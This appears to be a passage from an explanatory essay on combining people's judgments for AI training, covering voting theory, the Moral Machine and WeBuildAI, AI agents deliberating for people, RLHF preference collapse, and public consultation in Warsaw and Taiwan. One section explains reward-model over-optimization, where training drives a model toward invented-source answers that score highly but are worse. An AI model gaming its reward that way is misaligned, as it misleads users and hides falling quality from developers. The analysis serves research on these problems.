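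The guarantee also implies that the candidate agreeing with the most sampled judgments is at most 2ε worse than the best candidate, because the sample can make the chosen candidate look better by up to ε and the best one look worse by up to ε.

This is about the closest theory has come to justifying trust in decisions on issues nobody voted on, but the assumptions are demanding. The sampled issues must come from the same distribution as the issues the policy will face, which rules out the example with the ambiguous symptom. The people must be a random sample of the population, which hired raters are not. The sample must also be large compared with *V*. Bounds on the VC dimension of neural networks grow with the number of parameters, and large language models have billions, so a developer probably couldn't collect enough comparisons for the theorem to apply. Reward models may still succeed,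 since neural networks often generalize much better than such bounds suggest, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The guarantee also applies only to average agreement. If prompts about suicide make up 0.1% of the distribution, a policy could get every one of them wrong and lose only 0.1 percentage points of agreement. A developer could sample these prompts more often because they are important, but somebody has to decide how important they are. And a policy with 70% agreement may disappoint a different 30% of people on each issue or the same 30% every time.

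More data doesn't get around Arrow's theorem either. Qiu proves that when issues have three or more outcomes and the candidates include every combination of rankings, no method based on such samples can reliably do all of the following:

- respect unanimous preferences
- ignore irrelevant alternatives
- settle on an order for two outcomes whenever the population isn't evenly split between them.

Limits on the candidates can sometimes remove the conflict. Qiu imagines a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and prison for each of three defendants. One stole $5,000 and another stole $50,000, and the jury won't punish the smaller theft more harshly. The jury can always make its ranking for the $5,000 thief more lenient without breaking this rule, but it can't always make that ranking stricter. The third defendant's case is unrelated, so the jury can rearrange that ranking freely, even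 cycling through all three outcomes. Qiu proves that a single issue with this kind of freedom brings the impossibility back. Qiu also suggests that habits a language model learned before RLHF, such as treating similar cases alike, may limit the candidates as the jury's rule does, though less strictly.

### Models that vote for people

A developer can learn a model of each voter instead of a single policy, then count the votes the models predict whenever a new case comes up. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) calls this virtual democracy. It is close to Conitzer and colleagues' proposal to simulate a panel of raters, but researchers first tried it on much narrower problems.

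One was what a self-driving car should do if its brakes fail and it can't avoid hurting someone. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors compare two outcomes of such an accident. The data contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. Their system works in four steps:

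1. People compare pairs of outcomes. Each outcome is a list of features, such as the number of victims and their age, gender, health and species.
2. The system learns a set of weights for each person that predicts that person's comparisons. In this model, a gap of 1 in the weighted sums means an 84% chance of preferring the better outcome.
3. It averages everybody's weights into a single summary model.
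4. When the car faces a new dilemma, the system uses the summary model to find the outcome a voting rule would choose.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule in step 4 hardly matters. Under every common rule, including the Borda count and the Copeland rule, the outcome with the highest score in the summary model is a winner. The rules agree because the average in step 3 has already resolved the disagreements between voters, and the summary model treats the population as many noisy copies of one voter.

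The summary also makes decisions more consistent. Suppose half the voters rank five options in the order *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w*, and the other half rank them *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. The Borda count chooses *x*. If *u* and *v* are removed, it chooses *y*, though no voter has changed their mind. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the Borda count or the Copeland rule is applied to their summary model. That consistency is useful for a car that will face many different sets of options, but it arises because the summary can't represent two opposing camps.

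The researchers tested the system on simulated data and on the Moral Machine comparisons, not in cars. They intended it only for dilemmas in which every technical solution has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues presented in 2019, dealt with how a charity that transports donated food should choose a recipient, such as a food pantry or a housing authority, for each donation. The voters were donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. According to Kahng and colleagues, several of whom were also on the WeBuildAI team, each voter made roughly 100 comparisons between two recipients. They saw the type of donation and seven features, including the distance from the donor and the date of the recipient's last donation. The learned models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. When a new donation came in, each voter's model could rank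 hundreds of recipients, and a voting rule would combine the rankings.

*The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as one of several projects that found participants trust AI tools more when they understand how and why the tools use certain data. This is plausible when a tool uses seven features that a volunteer can name, but a reward model doesn't come with a list of named features.

Of the two systems, WeBuildAI came closer to practical use, because the people its decisions would affect helped to build it. But Kahng and colleagues describe deployment as a goal, so their paper isn't evidence that the algorithm ever assigned a donation. Neither system has a record of real decisions like that of the Method of Equal Shares.

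### Voting with imperfect predictions

A ranking of 300 recipients involves 44,850 pairwise comparisons, so a model that gets 90% of them right would get about 4,500 wrong. Kahng and colleagues therefore ask which voting rules would give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones.

In one model of prediction error, each predicted ranking is a scrambled version of the voter's true ranking, and every additional pair in the wrong order multiplies a prediction's probability by a constant φ, which is less than 1. Neighbouring options are therefore swapped more often than distant ones. If φ is 3/7, for example, predictions put neighbouring options in the right order 70% of the time, compared with 88% for options three places apart and 99.9% for options ten places apart. A predictor with good average accuracy can therefore be quite unreliable on close calls.

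Prediction errors can reverse a clear majority. Suppose 60% of voters rank *x* just above *y*, and the other 40% rank *y* ten places above *x*. If the model gets 70% of the close comparisons right, it predicts that about 42% of voters prefer *x*. Majority rule would choose *x* on the true rankings and *y* on the predicted ones, and adding voters would only make the mistake more certain. The Borda count puts *y* ahead in both cases, because *y*'s supporters rank it much higher than *x* and the model rarely gets those large gaps wrong.

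Kahng and colleagues prove more generally that if one option's average Borda score is far enough above another's, the probability that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also prove that rules which follow pairwise majorities, including Copeland and Kemeny, lack this protection.

The result gives developers a reason to prefer the Borda count when they have to predict votes. It doesn't show that the Borda count gives the right answer, and in this example the Borda count overrules 60% of the voters. The proof also assumes that the errors for different voters are independent, so they tend to cancel out. If the food models left out something every voter cares about, such as whether a pantry has a freezer, all the predictions could be wrong in the same direction, and adding voters wouldn't help. A single reward model for everybody is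 especially prone to such shared errors.

### What averaging does to minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) raise a different objection to the summary step in the Moral Machine system. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, they study a population of two groups, where the members of each group agree perfectly with one another, and ask how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

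Suppose 70% of people care only about the victims' ages, and 30% care only about whether the victims were crossing the road legally. If outcomes are equally likely to differ in every direction, the groups disagree about half of all pairs of outcomes. Averaging the groups' preferences gives age a weight of 0.7 and legality a weight of 0.3, so the minority gets its way in about 26% of the disputed cases, slightly less than its share of the population. The shortfall grows as the groups become more opposed.

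| Share of all cases on which the groups disagree | Share of those cases that a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 83% | 13% |
| 94% | 4% |

The majority can do even better by lying. If it claims a weight of 0.90 on age and −0.43 on legality, as though crossing legally should count against a person, the average weight on legality drops to zero and the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel out the minority this way. The minority can lie too, and sometimes neither side ever settles on a fixed claim, but whenever both do, the majority wins every disputed case.

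Getting 26% is still better for the minority than a separate majority vote on each case, which would give them nothing even if everyone were honest. The lying strategy also requires the majority to coordinate, which is hard to imagine for a million strangers on a website, though a small group of employees or volunteers might manage it. Neither defense of averaging helps much when the groups are strongly opposed, since even honest averaging then leaves the minority with very little.

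*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) had already defended the Moral Machine method on other grounds, showing that for natural choices of the voter model, the method selects the same outcome even if "better" means that a majority prefers it. But this result applies to votes predicted by the summary model, so it doesn't answer an objection about how the summary is made.

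Another rule that Feffer and colleagues discuss picks a voter at random and follows that person's preferences. This would decide exactly 30% of the disputes in the minority's favor and give nobody a reason to lie, but it would sometimes hand a decision to someone with very unusual views. WeBuildAI used the Borda count to combine the voters' predicted rankings instead of averaging weights, but Feffer and colleagues note that voters can manipulate the Borda count too.

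The version of the problem in which everyone answers honestly also applies to RLHF. If the reward model is a weighted sum of features and the comparisons cover every direction evenly, standard training on pooled comparisons gives weights in the same direction as this average. The minority would lose just as many disputes, although no step in training would look like a vote.

### AI agents that deliberate for people

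Feffer and colleagues want people to discuss their disagreements instead of relying on a formula alone, but few people have time to discuss every question about AI. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could take part in discussions on people's behalf.

In the main experiment, 746 people in the United States each went through three processes in random order. Each process dealt with an AI safety topic, such as privacy, and ended with a budget divided among four priorities.

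| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an AI agent, which then spoke for them in the discussion | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI model, which wrote the budget without a discussion | 6.1 |

Most participants preferred taking part themselves, but they liked having an agent better than leaving everything to a single model. The agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap and 82% of the perceived fairness gap between the single model and direct discussion. The remaining difference in perceived fairness between the agents and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

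The 68% comes from a questionnaire participants filled in after each process. By the same calculation, the agents recovered only about 58% of the gap when participants compared all three processes at the end, and about 40% in the ratings participants gave during the process.

Participation was also "direct" in an unusual sense, since each person talked only to machines. Some participants found the machines hard to keep up with. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which they had not tried. So the study doesn't show that agents provide most of what a citizens' assembly offers.

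Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately. But people change their minds when they take part, and an agent can only start from what they said in the interview. Even an agent that represents those opinions perfectly may misrepresent the ones they would have had after taking part. Participants moved an average of 15.4 percentage points of their budgets after a direct discussion and 13.9 points after the process with agents. In Winterthur, too, support from other people's groups strongly affected how members voted in the afternoon.

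How people instruct their agents also affects the result. Anthis and colleagues ran another 5,947 deliberations in which language models played both the agents and the people they represented. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what each simulated person wanted. For example, if someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group gave each priority 25 percent, the match would be 80 out of 100, because a fifth of the money went to different priorities than that person wanted.

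Simulated people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerated numbers worked less well than honest ones. Agents that spoke later or were based on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, and those based on Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to argue logically or to appeal to emotion made no significant difference.

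Persuasive people have an advantage in human discussions too, but giving everyone equal points in Winterthur limited that advantage. Nothing similar limited how much of the final budget each agent could determine. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting the number of turns each agent gets to speak, but haven't tested this.

The agents also agreed too easily. In an earlier experiment, they wrote policy statements on how to govern swarms of AI agents, and all 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round because the agents had already agreed. The researchers introduced budgets to force a conflict, so their main results come from a choice among four listed priorities, which is even more restricted than a city ballot.

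*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) runs a tougher test by comparing simulated deliberation with a real one. In 2017, a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers used survey records to build 498 agents for each language model and had them debate in groups of six. Among real panel members who took a side, support for resuming construction rose from 57% to 59%. One model's agents went from 47% to 44%, and another's fell from 70% to 45%. Debating did not consistently bring the agents closer to the real panel than reasoning alone did.

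### Results about language models and results about narrow cases

Only the agent study and the reactor study tested language models, and they give mixed evidence about how well models can represent people in a discussion. Participants were fairly happy with agents that had interviewed them, but agents built from survey records failed to reproduce a real panel. Neither study trained a model on the outcome, so neither shows that a reward model can extend people's judgments to new prompts.

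A short list of features almost completely describes the cases in the Moral Machine and WeBuildAI studies. Every food donation has a type and every recipient is some distance away, so a new case is mostly a new combination of familiar feature values. Nobody can write a similar list for everything a user might ask. The 90% accuracy of the food models is therefore very weak evidence of how accurate a reward model will be on unfamiliar prompts. It is more relevant to narrow questions within AI training, such as how much detail to include in answers about medication, if developers and raters can agree on which features matter.

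The objections apply to language models more readily than the successes do. If averaging gives a minority too little weight when everyone knows the relevant features, there is no reason to expect it to stop when the features are unknown. Kahng and colleagues' warning about majority rules also applies, because close calls will be at least as hard to predict for open-ended answers as for food donations. Qiu's guarantee and Dai and Fleisig's conditions don't depend on a narrow subject, but they describe what a developer would have to establish about a language model, and recounting the votes can't establish it.

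## Carrying out a result once and training a model on it

Once the computer in Winterthur had counted the points, the foundation only had to pay the winners. The vote gave the puppet theatre its money but didn't change the theatre itself. RLHF has a further step that a budget vote lacks, in which developers use the reward model's scores to change the model that writes the answers. How strongly they train it towards high scores affects how much of the raters' disagreement remains.

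### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

Developers want high scores, but they don't want the model to drift so far from its starting point that it writes nonsense. Halpern and colleagues give the classic objective, which trades one off against the other:

average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the model hasn't changed. It is calculated by dividing each answer's new probability by its starting probability, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results with the new probabilities as weights. A higher β makes the penalty smaller.

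Suppose raters split 60 to 40 between two answers that the starting model gives equally often. The reward model scores the majority's answer higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.405, so we can set the rewards to 0.405 and 0.

| How often the model gives each answer | Average reward | Divergence | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.203 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
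| 60% / 40% | 0.243 | 0.020 | **0.223** | 0.241 |
| 98.3% / 1.7% | 0.399 | 0.607 | −0.208 | **0.338** |
| 100% / 0% | 0.405 | 0.693 | −0.288 | 0.336 |

The figures in bold are the highest totals that any mix of the two answers can reach. The idealised formula for the trained policy gives the exact mix that reaches them: starting probability × exp(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In this example, it multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by 1.5 at β = 1, 7.6 at β = 5 and 58 at β = 10. The trained model therefore splits its answers 60/40, 88/12 or 98/2, although the raters and the reward model are the same each time.

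Developers mostly work at the high end of this range. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the typical weight on the penalty as between 0.01 and 0.1, which puts β between 10 and 100. At β = 10, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. At β = 100, even a 51/49 split becomes about 98/2. With no penalty, the model would always give the answer that the 51% prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this outcome preference collapse. Real training may stop before it reaches the exact solution, and Xiao and colleagues say OpenAI appeared to limit the problem by stopping early.

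Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. If the 40% made a mistake, a model that answers 98/2 has corrected most of it. Slocum and colleagues concede that exaggerating the majority somewhat can help for this reason. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed in 37% of cases, and researchers think much of that was noise. But if the 40% want something different, only 2% of the model's answers reflect their preference. Under the Method of Equal Shares, a group of that size with a shared project would have kept its part of the budget.

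Researchers also disagree about what causes the exaggeration. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cause is maximising average reward, and the penalty only counteracts it. The table supports the second view, since a heavier penalty restores the 60/40 mix and the mix disappears entirely without a penalty. But the penalty is a clumsy remedy because it also ties the model to its starting point. If the starting model gave the majority's answer only 10% of the time, training at β = 1 would raise this to just 14%.

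Both groups who studied the penalty therefore propose rewarding variety directly. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers, which in theory gives a 60/40 split regardless of the starting model. In their tests, this reduced the gap between the trained model and the reward model's preferences by 29% for one small model and 41% for another. Slocum and colleagues still tie the trained model to the starting model but weight variety separately. When they trained a model to write stories about a doctor, their method produced more varied names and families than standard training. Raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to make word choices more random, also increased variety but produced many non-words. They got the best results from a setting between standard training and a proportional mix, because quality fell when they increased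 variety further.

### How much variety models actually lose

The formula predicts that preference training makes a model's answers less varied. Trained models' answers are less varied than those of the models they started from, but preference training seems to account for only part of the reduction.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared stages of training in Olmo 3, an open model family with a published version for every stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and used a program to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version reasons step by step before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. This table gives each change as a percentage of the original model's variety.

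| | Fine-tuning on example answers | Direct Preference Optimization | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Only the middle stage uses preferences between answers. It removed a good deal of variety from Instruct but very little from Think, which had already lost most of its variety by imitating example answers from just two other models. A third version, which skipped the first two stages, kept 93% of its variety. On a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its variety, more than its average loss.

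The narrowing may begin earlier still. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from two model families and also found that most of the similarity existed before preference training. They then fine-tuned a model on about a thousand examples, including one that began "Time is a sandwich". When they asked the model for a metaphor about time, it never mentioned sandwiches and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. They conclude that models learn to favour such answers from their original training text, before any rater is involved.

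How much variety disappears also depends on how researchers measure it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which introduced the 100 prompts, reported that models repeat themselves and one another. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of the measured similarity arises because the answers respond to the same prompt, though some remains after they allow for this. This objection matters less for studies that compare training stages using the same prompts. But *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found that, in one Llama model, the number of answers that differed in ways that mattered for the task did not collapse after preference training and sometimes rose.

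Some of the variety lost in training was not worth keeping. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared two Llama models and found that the original model's answers were about three times as diverse, but the trained model's answers scored about six times as high for quality. Judges also preferred the trained Olmo models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time.

None of these measurements of variety compares a model's answers with how raters split. They show that models' answers become less varied, but not that answers preferred by a 40% minority of raters typically make up 2% of the model's answers. Also, some of the preferences used to train Olmo came from another model rather than from human raters.

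### When higher scores mean worse answers

Training can exaggerate the majority's preference even with a perfect reward model. If the reward model is imperfect, training can also lead to over-optimization, in which further training raises the scores it gives while the answers get worse.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The starting model gives a vague answer about half the time and a clear one about half the time. Once in 10,000 times, it gives an answer that supports its claims with an invented source, which no rater has seen. The true values of the vague answer, the clear answer and the one with the invented source are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3.

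| β | Clear answer | Invented source | Average score from the reward model | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 87% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 88% | 7% | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 18% | 81% | 2.63 | −0.63 |

At first, training does what the developer wants. The clear answer replaces the vague one, and the invented source is too rare to matter. Past a certain point, training mostly amplifies the reward model's mistake, but the developer can't tell this from the scores because they keep going up.

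Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in 2023. Instead of hiring people to judge every answer, they used a fixed "gold" reward model and trained other reward models on its judgments. As a policy moved away from the starting model, its gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then fell. They varied the number of comparisons but didn't find a clear rule for how it affects the turning point.

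Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They find that the achievable improvement grows roughly with

√(min(log *M*, *K*))

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence the developer allows. The reasoning is fairly simple. A dataset of *M* comparisons contains at most 2*M* different answers, so the most it can do is point to the best of them. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of many answers improves very slowly as their number grows. A hundred times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 3,000, raises the achievable improvement by only about a quarter. The developer should let the divergence grow with the logarithm of *M* and stop there, since the data can't support any more.

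The formula closely fitted the experimental results. The experiments used a large gold model to judge answers to 1,000 prompts, with up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models of three sizes. All the judgments came from a single gold model, so they couldn't reflect a real conflict between judges. Developers can use the result to estimate how far to trust a reward model's accuracy, but not to decide what to do about a 60/40 split.

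Over-optimization can happen even without a reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), researchers have found it in methods that train directly on comparisons, sometimes before the model has gone through the data once.

A mild version of the same problem occurs in cities, where applicants can learn what voters like and make their proposals look more appealing. But a person has to write each proposal, and voters read it before anyone spends the money. Training searches automatically for high-scoring answers and often finds ones that no rater has checked.

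### Giving different answers at different times

In other respects, the AI developer is better off. A city that needs one bridge can't split it between two sites, so the side that loses the vote gets nothing. A model answers the same question many times and can give each side's answer some of the time. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating mixes of answers, rather than single answers, as the options in a collective choice. They argue that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, because any one answer leaves out something relevant.

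Varying a model's answers can reduce how often users get the one they prefer. In the 60/40 example, a model that always gives the majority's answer gives 60% of users the one they prefer. If it varies its answers 60/40, the majority get their preferred answer 60% of the time and the minority get theirs 40% of the time instead of never, so only 52% of all answers match what the user wanted. Each user's answer also depends on chance, which is hard to defend if the question is about a medicine.

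A model could get around this by putting several answers in the same response. Conitzer and colleagues point to voting rules that choose a small set of winners, which the model could present as a list. A list is closer to a participatory budget than a randomly chosen answer is, because every user sees what each side got. It works for a question about policy but not for a request for one short poem.

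### What to do about a majority cycle

Mixing answers is most useful when no single answer beats each of the others in a majority vote. The 23 ballots for which three well-known voting rules give three different rankings contain such a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. If a model always gave the same one of these answers, a majority would prefer another.

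A maximal lottery, a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, doesn't have to break the cycle at an arbitrary point. With three options, each one's share is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two:

| Answer | Contest between the other two | Margin | Share in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | 3 | 3/11, or 27% |
| B | C beats A | 7 | 7/11, or 64% |
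| C | A beats B | 1 | 1/11, or 9% |

To check this, suppose someone proposes always answering A instead. A beats B by one vote, and the lottery picks B seven times out of 11. A loses to C by seven votes, and the lottery picks C once out of 11. Weighted by these chances, the gain and the loss cancel out, and the same happens with always answering B or always answering C.

The lottery gives C the smallest share of the three answers, but standard RLHF on the same ballots would give C the highest reward because it has the highest Borda count. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often, training at β = 10 makes it produce C about 62% of the time, B 35% and A 3%. At β = 100, it produces C more than 99% of the time.

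A city could also hold such a lottery, but it would draw once and keep the result for decades. A model draws again for every user, so over many conversations each answer appears roughly in proportion to its chance of being drawn.

Maximal lotteries don't protect minorities in general, though. Halpern and colleagues explain that if one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always gives that answer. In the 60/40 example the result is 100/0, which is even harsher on the minority than standard training at β = 10.

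### Training without scores

Nobody can write out a lottery over every possible answer to every prompt, so Nash learning from human feedback approximates one by training. The developer starts with a model that predicts which of two answers raters would prefer. The policy and an opponent made from its earlier versions each write an answer, and the policy learns to write the one that raters would probably prefer. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Because the method compares answers in pairs instead of scoring each one, it can represent a cycle in raters' preferences, which a reward model can't.

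The method also has the best possible guarantee on distortion, the worst-case loss of average benefit. Gölz and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds even when the developer limits how far the policy may move from the starting model. It doesn't depend on the starting model, how strict the limit is or how the developer selects pairs for comparison. If η, which measures the reliability of people's choices, is 10, the method achieves at least about a fifth of the best average benefit any policy could reach within the limit.

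Standard RLHF does much worse under such a limit. Its distortion can grow exponentially with η. If the developer doesn't choose the two answers in each pair independently, the distortion may have no bound for a given η.

This is a good reason to take Nash learning seriously, but the guarantee covers only the average benefit, so a policy can meet it while doing nothing for a minority. Slocum and colleagues also object that methods of this kind need complex training setups in which several policies interact. The developer still has to learn the preference model from comparisons, and that model can be wrong about answers no rater has seen.

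### Several reward models, or one for each user

Developers can also keep disagreement alive by training more than one reward model. They do this for two quite different reasons.

To guard against over-optimization, some researchers train several reward models on similar data and give an answer credit only if the models agree, for example by using the lowest score. If three models score the invented source 3, 0 and −1, it gets −1, and training discourages it. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods reduced over-optimization. The methods can't help if all the models make the same mistake, and they do nothing for a minority, since the models are all trained to predict the same pooled judgments.

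Others want each reward model to represent different people. Usually the developer sorts raters into groups by age, country or how they answer, and fits a reward model to each group. Some of the researchers behind Halpern and colleagues' survey have proposed a method that doesn't need groups and instead fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the split among raters. In the 60/40 example, models with 60% of the weight would score one answer higher, and the rest would score the other higher. The developer could then train a policy on each model and pick one at random for each conversation, according to the weights. Users would get a 60/40 mix overall even if each policy always gave the same answer.

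With several policies, the system can also show a user several answers or use the policy that best fits the user's request. However, this requires more training and leaves less data for each group. If Aouad and colleagues' formula applied to each group separately, splitting 300,000 comparisons among ten groups would lower the achievable improvement by only about 10%. A small group with a few hundred comparisons would lose much more. People of the same age or from the same country may also disagree with each other, so grouping them this way may just move the 60/40 split inside the group.

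Personalization adapts the model to each user. No developer has enough data to fit a separate reward model for every person from scratch, so these methods treat each user as a combination of a few shared components and estimate that combination from a handful of the user's choices. If the estimates were right, everyone in the 60/40 example would get the answer they prefer, compared with 60% of users under a single fixed answer and 52% under a 60/40 mix. A city cannot do the same, because residents who want different bridges still have to share one.

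Personalization solves the problem well for matters of taste, such as how long an answer should be, but it is riskier for political questions. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow what users read and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to limit it. Personalization also can't settle what a model should do when one person's request affects somebody else. If a user wants help writing an insulting letter to a neighbour, the neighbour has an interest in the answer too.

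### Correcting a bad result

Winterthur's committee gives out money every year, so the organisers could redesign the vote in 2025 after seeing what had confused members in 2024. The redesign couldn't undo the 2024 awards, because the projects had already won their money. But a poor choice in 2024 affected one project for a limited time, and in the 2025 round each project had a committee member checking on it. Audiences could also judge the shows for themselves, and applicants who lost could try again.

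A developer can replace a model for all its users at once, which a city cannot do with a bridge, and can test the new version before anyone relies on it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting new human judgments on examples held out of training, along with safety tests and prompts designed to make the model fail. Tests like these could catch the invented source, which would never show up in the reward model's own scores.

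A bad result is harder to notice from outside the company, because each user sees one answer and can't tell whether the model gives it 60% of the time or 98%. Someone who suspects a problem can ask the same question 16 times, as Karouzos and colleagues did. A model that split its answers 60/40 would have about a 0.03% chance of giving the majority's answer every time, compared with 72% for a model that split them 98/2. But someone has to think of testing that particular question, and the test shows only that the answers are narrow, so finding out whether people mind still requires asking them.

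Narrow answers also make retraining less effective. Suppose the developer collects new comparisons by having the trained model answer each prompt twice. If the model split 50/50 between the majority's answer and the minority's, the two answers would differ in about 500 of 1,000 pairs. With a split of roughly 98/2, they differ in about 34, and raters can't choose the minority's answer over the majority's in the rest. This is like a city keeping most of last year's losing projects off the next ballot. The developer can avoid this by including answers from the starting model or from people.

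The effect of another round of training also depends on which model the developer starts from. Training the model that already answers 98/2 again with the same rewards at β = 10 has the same effect as a single round at β = 20, and raises the majority's answer to 99.97%. Starting again from the original model avoids this accumulation but loses whatever else the model learned in the first round.

Some evidence suggests that retraining can restore variety. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 started from an early version of Think that had already lost most of its variety. Training on examples from a wider range of sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Fortier and colleagues' work on metaphors suggests that the result depends on what a developer tries to restore. One added example was enough to make a model use the comparison it already used most in 48% to 92% of its answers, but the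 model adopted the sandwich comparison only after five to seven repetitions. A minority view that the starting model rarely expresses may need similar repetition.

Users can correct some of this themselves. Karouzos and colleagues argue that changes made after training can't recover lost variety, but the only change they tested was turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured variety. A user could ask for several different views, but people who don't realise that the first answer was one of several have little reason to ask.

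## Public mandates and company sponsors

Someone who thinks a model's answers are too narrow can complain to the developer, but the developer doesn't have to act. Residents often have more power over a city budget. How much more depends on who starts the process, who is entitled to take part, who must follow the result, and who can lose office or face a lawsuit for ignoring it.

### From binding votes to optional advice

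Warsaw's participatory budget is legally binding. A 2018 amendment to Poland's law on municipal government requires Warsaw and other large cities to hold a vote every year on at least 0.5% of their spending. Residents can take part even if they aren't Polish citizens. The council must put the winning projects in the city budget, and it may not remove them or change them substantially. If it did, the state body that supervises local finances could annul the budget resolution, and voters could remove the councillors at the next election. The law doesn't guarantee that the city will finish the projects on time.

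vTaiwan, a consultation process in Taiwan, has influenced national policy without this kind of legal force. It grew out of the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when students occupied the legislature for three weeks to protest against a trade agreement with China. According to Pressian's *조롱만 하는 SNS?*, a Korean article about the process, the government then asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers and activists, to build a platform for discussing policy.

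Anyone can join vTaiwan online. It relies on Polis, a program in which people write short statements and agree with, disagree with or skip other people's. They can't reply to each other. Polis groups people who vote alike and highlights the statements that opposing groups both support.

In 2015, about 900 people cast more than 30,000 votes on what to do about Uber, which was competing with taxis in Taiwan without registering as a transport company. Ninety-five percent of participants agreed that the government should use the occasion to improve the taxi industry. Nearly 2,000 people then followed a livestreamed meeting between Uber, taxi groups and three ministries. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences, the taxi drivers promised better service, and the transport ministry promised to revise its rules in line with the points of agreement. But in 2016, a change in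 the law increased the fines for Uber drivers. Uber left Taiwan and its drivers protested, though it later returned by working with car rental companies.

The ministry had made a political promise, but no law obliged the government to follow vTaiwan's results. Chris Horton reported in MIT Technology Review in 2018 that this lack of legal force was one of the main criticisms of the process. vTaiwan was still influential. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, credit it with over 200,000 participants and contributions to 26 pieces of legislation. The legislation figure may be too high, since Yu-Tang Hsiao and colleagues wrote in a 2018 paper that people had discussed 26 issues, more than 80% of which had led to decisive government action.

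vTaiwan has also dealt with AI. In December 2024 it co-hosted a discussion to gather input for a planned law, and a year later the legislature passed the AI Basic Act. Mok and Chu (2026), in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, describe a short law of 20 clauses that favours innovation where existing rules conflict with new technology and sets no specific penalties. The order of events doesn't show that the participants shaped any of this.

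In ordinary AI training, the company starts the process and chooses the raters. The raters have no right to have the model follow their judgments, and the company may discard any comparison. Its managers answer to a board and to investors. A regulator could act if the company misled the public about how it used the comparisons, or if the model's behaviour was illegal, but overruling the raters isn't an offence.

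| | Who starts it | Who can take part | Who must follow the result | What people can do if nobody follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw's city budget | The city, because national law requires it | Residents | The city council | State supervisors can annul the budget, and voters can remove councillors |
| vTaiwan | Volunteers and government bodies | Anyone online | Nobody, though ministries have made promises | Voters can remove the government |
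| Winterthur's committee | A private foundation | Residents drawn by lot | The foundation, by its own decision | Criticise the foundation publicly |
| AI training | The company | People the company hires or invites | Nobody | Customers can leave |

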